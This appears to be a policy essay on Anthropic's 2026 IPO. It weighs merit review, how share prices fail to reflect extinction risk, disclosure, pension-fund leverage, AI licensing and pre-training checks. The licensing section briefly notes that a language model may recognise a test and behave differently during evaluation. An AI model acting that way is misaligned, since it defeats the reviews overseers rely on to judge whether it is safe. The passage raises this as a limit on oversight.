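
States could still apply merit review after 1933. In December 1980 Massachusetts judged Apple's shares too risky and barred their sale to its residents in the company's IPO. Opponents of merit review have cited the case ever since, though nobody keeps a list of the worthless shares that states kept off the market. In 1996 Congress ended state merit review for shares listed on the main national exchanges. States can still pursue fraud, but none could have rejected Anthropic's IPO as too risky, because the company listed on Nasdaq.

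### What merit review would have tested

Mainland China kept merit review for much longer. Before it moved to a registration system, in stages between 2019 and 2023, a committee of its securities regulator decided which companies could go public. To list on the main boards, a company needed a profit in each of the previous three years, totaling more than 30 million yuan (about $4 million). The regulator also held down offering prices and sometimes stopped new listings for months because the market was falling.

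A company with Anthropic's accounts would have failed the profit test. Wang put its net loss for 2025 at $42 billion. 联合早报 put the loss for the first half of 2026 at $80.7 billion, although nearly 90% of that came from a non-cash change in the value of convertible notes. The committee could have rejected Anthropic for its losses without considering AI safety, and could have approved a profitable company whose models were far more dangerous.

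American merit reviewers would probably have argued about the price. According to 中国新闻周刊's *又一场“天价豪赌”来了* (2026) ("Here comes another sky-high gamble"), the research firm New Constructs called the offering the most ridiculous IPO of 2026. But Aswath Damodaran, a valuation expert at New York University, had estimated that Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.475 trillion in total. That is close to the $1.5 trillion implied by the offering price on a fully diluted count, which includes shares that employees and others have a right to acquire later. State guidelines also covered unequal voting rights, so a reviewer might have objected to the founders' 50.1%. Both objections concern whether buyers get a fair deal.

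China once used stock market listings to protect people other than investors. From 2003 to 2014, companies in heavily polluting industries, such as steel, chemicals and mining, had to pass a check by environmental officials before they could sell shares. A securities regulator could not rely on a similar check by AI specialists in the United States, because no body there certifies AI models before companies build or sell them.

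### The people who were not asked

Justin Brown objected in DMNews that the prospectus warns only the people buying the shares. Investors can buy the gains, he wrote, but "nobody can buy out of the downside." Wang had made much the same complaint in October.

The Beijing News (新京报) broadened the objection the day after trading began, in its commentary *拿下史上最大IPO，谁有权定义AI安全边界？* (2026) ("After the biggest IPO in history, who has the right to define the limits of AI safety?"). It argued that AI also affects workers, ordinary users, public institutions and other countries, so a few companies' founders, investors and engineers should not decide its future alone. In the newspaper's view, the listing had shown that the market would pay an enormous price for frontier AI, but not why Anthropic was entitled to choose a direction for everyone else.

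The historian Jill Lepore (2026), in *Anthropic上市与天堂的货币化* ("Anthropic's listing and the monetisation of paradise"), compared the prospectus to one from 1833. John Adolphus Etzler, a German engineer, promised to show within ten years how machines could create a paradise without work, and offered $20 shares in an association for improving the human condition. In the 1840s his British followers bought shares in a society that sent settlers to Venezuela, where the colony failed and many of them died. Most of the adults who sailed had chosen to join, and people elsewhere lost nothing when the scheme collapsed, whereas Anthropic's warning concerns people who have never heard of the company.

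Buying a share is not meaningful consent to the danger, because people who refuse to buy face the same risk of extinction. Investors also help pay for the work and may profit from it. The stronger complaint is therefore that nobody with a duty to the public authorised the risk.

It would be impossible to require everyone's consent to a risk. Drivers, airlines and power stations impose small risks on people who never agreed to them, and almost nothing would be legal if any one person could veto a risk. Governments usually limit such risks and make whoever causes harm pay compensation. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so protection depends on the limits, which a prospectus does not set.

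### What extinction does to a share price

Investors' decisions do little to protect everyone from extinction. They might do so by accident if the danger made Anthropic's shares much less attractive, because dangerous companies would then find it harder to raise money.

Suppose an investor has $83 and can buy either one Anthropic share or a government bond. If humanity survives the next year, the share will be worth $91.30 on average and the bond $86.32. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone during the year lowers the share's expected value to 0.9 × $91.30, or $82.17, and the bond's to 0.9 × $86.32, or $77.69. The share's expected value is 5.8% higher than the bond's with or without this risk, so an investor who preferred the share before learning of the danger has no financial reason to change their mind.

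Semafor published joke risk factors in September. In one, the company invites investors to value it through "the terminal value of our assets" and then regrets the word "terminal". Terminal value is a standard term for the value of a company's profits after the last year of a forecast. The joke points to a real exception, because the risk of extinction reduces the value of distant profits more than that of early ones. If the chance of extinction is 1% a year, humanity has a 98% chance of surviving until a payment due in two years, but only an 82% chance of surviving until one due in twenty.

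Much of Anthropic's value depends on profits far in the future, so a risk to everyone would lower its price compared with a bond that matures soon. The same is true of a forest whose trees will be ready to cut in twenty years. Investors would discount both for the wait, no matter who caused the danger. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish have argued that if people expected AI to end the world, interest rates would rise because people would have less reason to save. Every borrower would pay the higher rate, including those who had nothing to do with AI.

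A company's shareholders can bear a tiny share of the cost of a risk to everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's work raises the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and that each person would value avoiding certain death at $1 million. The added risk then costs each person $1,000. Across 8.2 billion people, that is $8.2 trillion, more than five times the company's fully diluted value at the offering price. If Anthropic has 10 million shareholders, they bear $10 billion of the cost, less than 1% of the company's value.

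Even that $10 billion will not affect the price much. Each investor bears the $1,000 whether or not they own the shares, and one small investor's decision will not stop the company. A well-informed, entirely self-interested investor can therefore believe the warning and still buy.

### Disasters that investors can price

Investors have better reasons to worry about disasters that harm Anthropic but leave other investments intact. The table compares $83 in Anthropic shares with $83 in a fund that owns shares worldwide. Each event has a 5% chance, and the losses are invented.

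| Event | Loss on Anthropic | Loss on the fund | Expected value of Anthropic shares | Expected value of the fund | Change in Anthropic's value relative to the fund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction | 100% | 100% | $78.85 | $78.85 | 0% |
| A disaster that kills millions of people | 100% | 50% | $78.85 | $80.93 | −2.6% |
| An accident followed by a ban on Anthropic's models | 60% | 2% | $80.51 | $82.92 | −2.9% |

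On these numbers, investors would discount Anthropic's shares most for the risk of a ban, which would kill nobody, and not at all for the risk of extinction. The calculation leaves out that people need money more after a global disaster, which would make investors discount the shares more for the middle case. Even then, the share price would be a poor measure of how much harm the company might do.

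Real investors do pay attention to the smaller dangers. In the Morningstar interview, rogue models and local opposition to data centres both came up as challenges for Anthropic. 中国新闻周刊 reported that shares in some data-centre and power companies fell after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, because investors feared that new regulation would delay construction. Anthropic has to pay about $70.7 billion in purchase and lease commitments within 12 months of the end of September, so a long interruption to its sales would be very expensive. Lepore noticed that the prospectus lists even fear of extinction as a commercial risk, since it could damage the company's reputation and brand.

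These costs give Anthropic a reason to prevent accidents, but only up to a point, because shareholders have limited liability and cannot lose more than they invested. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. If an AI system helped someone cause a pandemic on that scale and a court held Anthropic responsible for all of it, the company's entire value at the offering price would cover less than a tenth of the damage. Li's advice to consider Anthropic's liability therefore works for accidents the company could pay for, but it becomes less useful as disasters get bigger, and the bigger disasters are what started the argument.

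### Replies in defence of the present system

Defenders of the SEC can answer that securities law was never meant to license technology. When Moderna raised about $600 million from the public in December 2018, it had no approved products. Investors judged whether the company might make money, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would decide whether its medicines were safe enough to sell.

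This defence of the SEC is good, but it works only if someone else examines the product, so accepting it means accepting most of the critics' case. AI laws already in force in California and the EU partly meet that need, but no US agency has to approve a frontier model before a company trains or releases it. That gap is the problem, and changing the rules for share offerings would be an awkward way to fill it. Google's parent company has been public since 2004, so a safety test at the IPO stage would never apply to a new Google model. Anthropic would have faced such a test only once, in November 2026, and could then have built much more dangerous systems without returning to the SEC.

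The SEC also lacks the expertise. Lawyers and accountants do most of its reviews, and even METR's specialists disagreed over how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. But the agency can demand competent evidence about a subject without understanding it. Since 2021 it has required mining companies to base their published reserve estimates on the work of a "qualified person" with relevant experience. It could similarly require AI companies to include an independent evaluator's findings on dangerous capabilities. The SEC would still not be judging the offering, but investors and everyone else would have firmer evidence than the company's own account.

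Another reply is that refusing a listing would have left the same models in private hands. Anthropic would still have had its private investors, customers, chips and researchers. A refusal would also have kept the S-1 out of public view, and buyers of Anthropic's shares would have had no claims under Section 11.

Still, the public's money matters. Wang put Anthropic's total private fundraising at $122 billion and argued that private markets had no bigger buyers left. The public offering raised about $93.5 billion in a few days. If Wang was right about the private market, a refusal by public investors would have slowed the company's expansion, which might have made the world safer or let a less careful competitor take the lead.

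The most persuasive defence is that people other than investors read prospectuses. *The LLM Public Offering* expected SEC disclosure to force frontier AI companies to reveal information they had kept private. Analysts told Lim that Anthropic's disclosures could bring it more scrutiny from regulators, and the nonprofits that sued it in November could cite company leaders' warnings. Legislators who want to know what Claude has done can now start from statements Anthropic made under threat of liability.

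Past experience with disclosure is mixed. In 1986, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, Congress required American factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, although some of the fall came from changes in how companies measured them. Neighbours and journalists could compare factories with one another and from year to year.

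A 2010 law used the SEC's reporting system to help people other than investors. It required companies to investigate whether certain minerals in their products had financed armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that peace and security there had not improved. Many companies could not determine where their minerals came from. Anthropic's warnings have a similar weakness because they contain few figures that outsiders can check or compare.

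### Large investors

Pension funds have more reason than most shareholders to care about harm to other people, because they own a small part of almost everything. New York City's comptroller advises the city's five public pension funds, which together hold roughly $300 billion. If the funds put $1 billion of this into Anthropic, and a cyberattack by a Claude model then reduced the value of their other holdings by 2%, they would lose about $6 billion on those holdings, six times their stake in the company.

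The best time for such an investor to demand safeguards is before an offering, when the company still needs buyers. The comptroller, Mark Levine, wrote a letter about the offering on 14 October, twelve days before the S-1 became public. Once the sale was over, large funds had little formal power, since Anthropic's founders can outvote all the outside shareholders combined. The funds can sell their shares, but someone else will then own them. Funds that track an index have to buy whatever companies it includes.

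Even a fund that owned part of every company in the world would struggle to account for the risk of extinction, which cancels out of its calculations as it does for any other investor. Its managers also owe their duty to its members. New York's teachers and police officers have a good claim to a say in how the city invests their pensions, but nobody chose them to represent people in Lagos or Manila.

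### A licensing body

The SEC cannot make a company prove that an AI model is safe enough before selling it, but an AI licensing body would. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed such an agency to the US Senate in May 2023. American drug law moved from disclosure to approval after a disaster. The federal law of 1906 mostly required honest labels on medicines. In 1937 a company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and it killed more than 100 people. The main federal charge available was that the label was misleading, because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one did not.

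Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. An application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected, much as a share registration takes effect after 20 days. But the FDA could object to the drug itself, even if its label was truthful.

An AI agency could license a dangerous language model even after an honest and careful review, because the model may recognise a test and behave differently. A drug trial can avoid this problem by measuring side effects in patients who do not know how the researchers want them to react. A licence for finished products could also come too late, as could a charter rule about releases.

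Licensing would also give the government more control over companies it has quarrelled with. An administration that wanted to retaliate against a company for its speech, as a federal court found in Anthropic's case, could call the company's models unsafe and refuse it a licence. Judges might hesitate to overrule such a decision on a technical question. Requiring the government to publish its reasons and allowing quick appeals would reduce this danger but not remove it.

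### Checks before development

The laws that Amodei proposed in November, which would also make risk assessments mandatory, would move some of the decisions to an earlier stage. A regulator with the power to block risky training could act before a dangerous model was built. But it would have to rely on forecasts, because nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. The best evidence would be the behaviour of earlier models, and a new one might behave in ways nobody expected.

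He suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. How far this would set a lab back depends on how much the model would speed up research. If it would double the lab's pace, a 90-day wait would leave the lab 90 days of old-pace work behind where it could have been, and the lab would need another 45 days at double speed to catch up. If the model would increase the pace by only 20%, the lab would fall 18 days of work behind and catch up in 15. The rule would therefore delay labs most when AI was accelerating research most, which is when evaluators would most need the time.

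David Sacks's charge that the November plan is regulatory capture has some basis. If a mandatory assessment cost $50 million, it would use up about six and a half hours of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the cash of a start-up with $100 million. The agency might also come to depend on the biggest labs for staff, testing methods and information about new models.

Legislators could answer much of the cost objection by exempting companies below a certain size or level of computing power, and by funding the evaluations with a fee that rises with revenue. The agency's dependence on the labs would be harder to fix, because few people understand frontier models without having worked on them. But investors face the same shortage of independent knowledge, and they have even less access to the models and no power to demand it. Sacks's objection is a reason to watch who writes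 the rules and who staffs the agency, but it applies at least as strongly to letting the labs judge themselves.

None of these American arrangements would bind a lab in China. Tham (2026) argued in *Is Anthropic hallucinating when it calls for an AI development break?* that effective guard rails would have to come from both the United States and China, since they lead AI research. An agreement between them could cover most of the companies able to build the most dangerous systems. Singaporeans like Li and Tham would have no vote on its terms, though their government could ask to join the negotiations.
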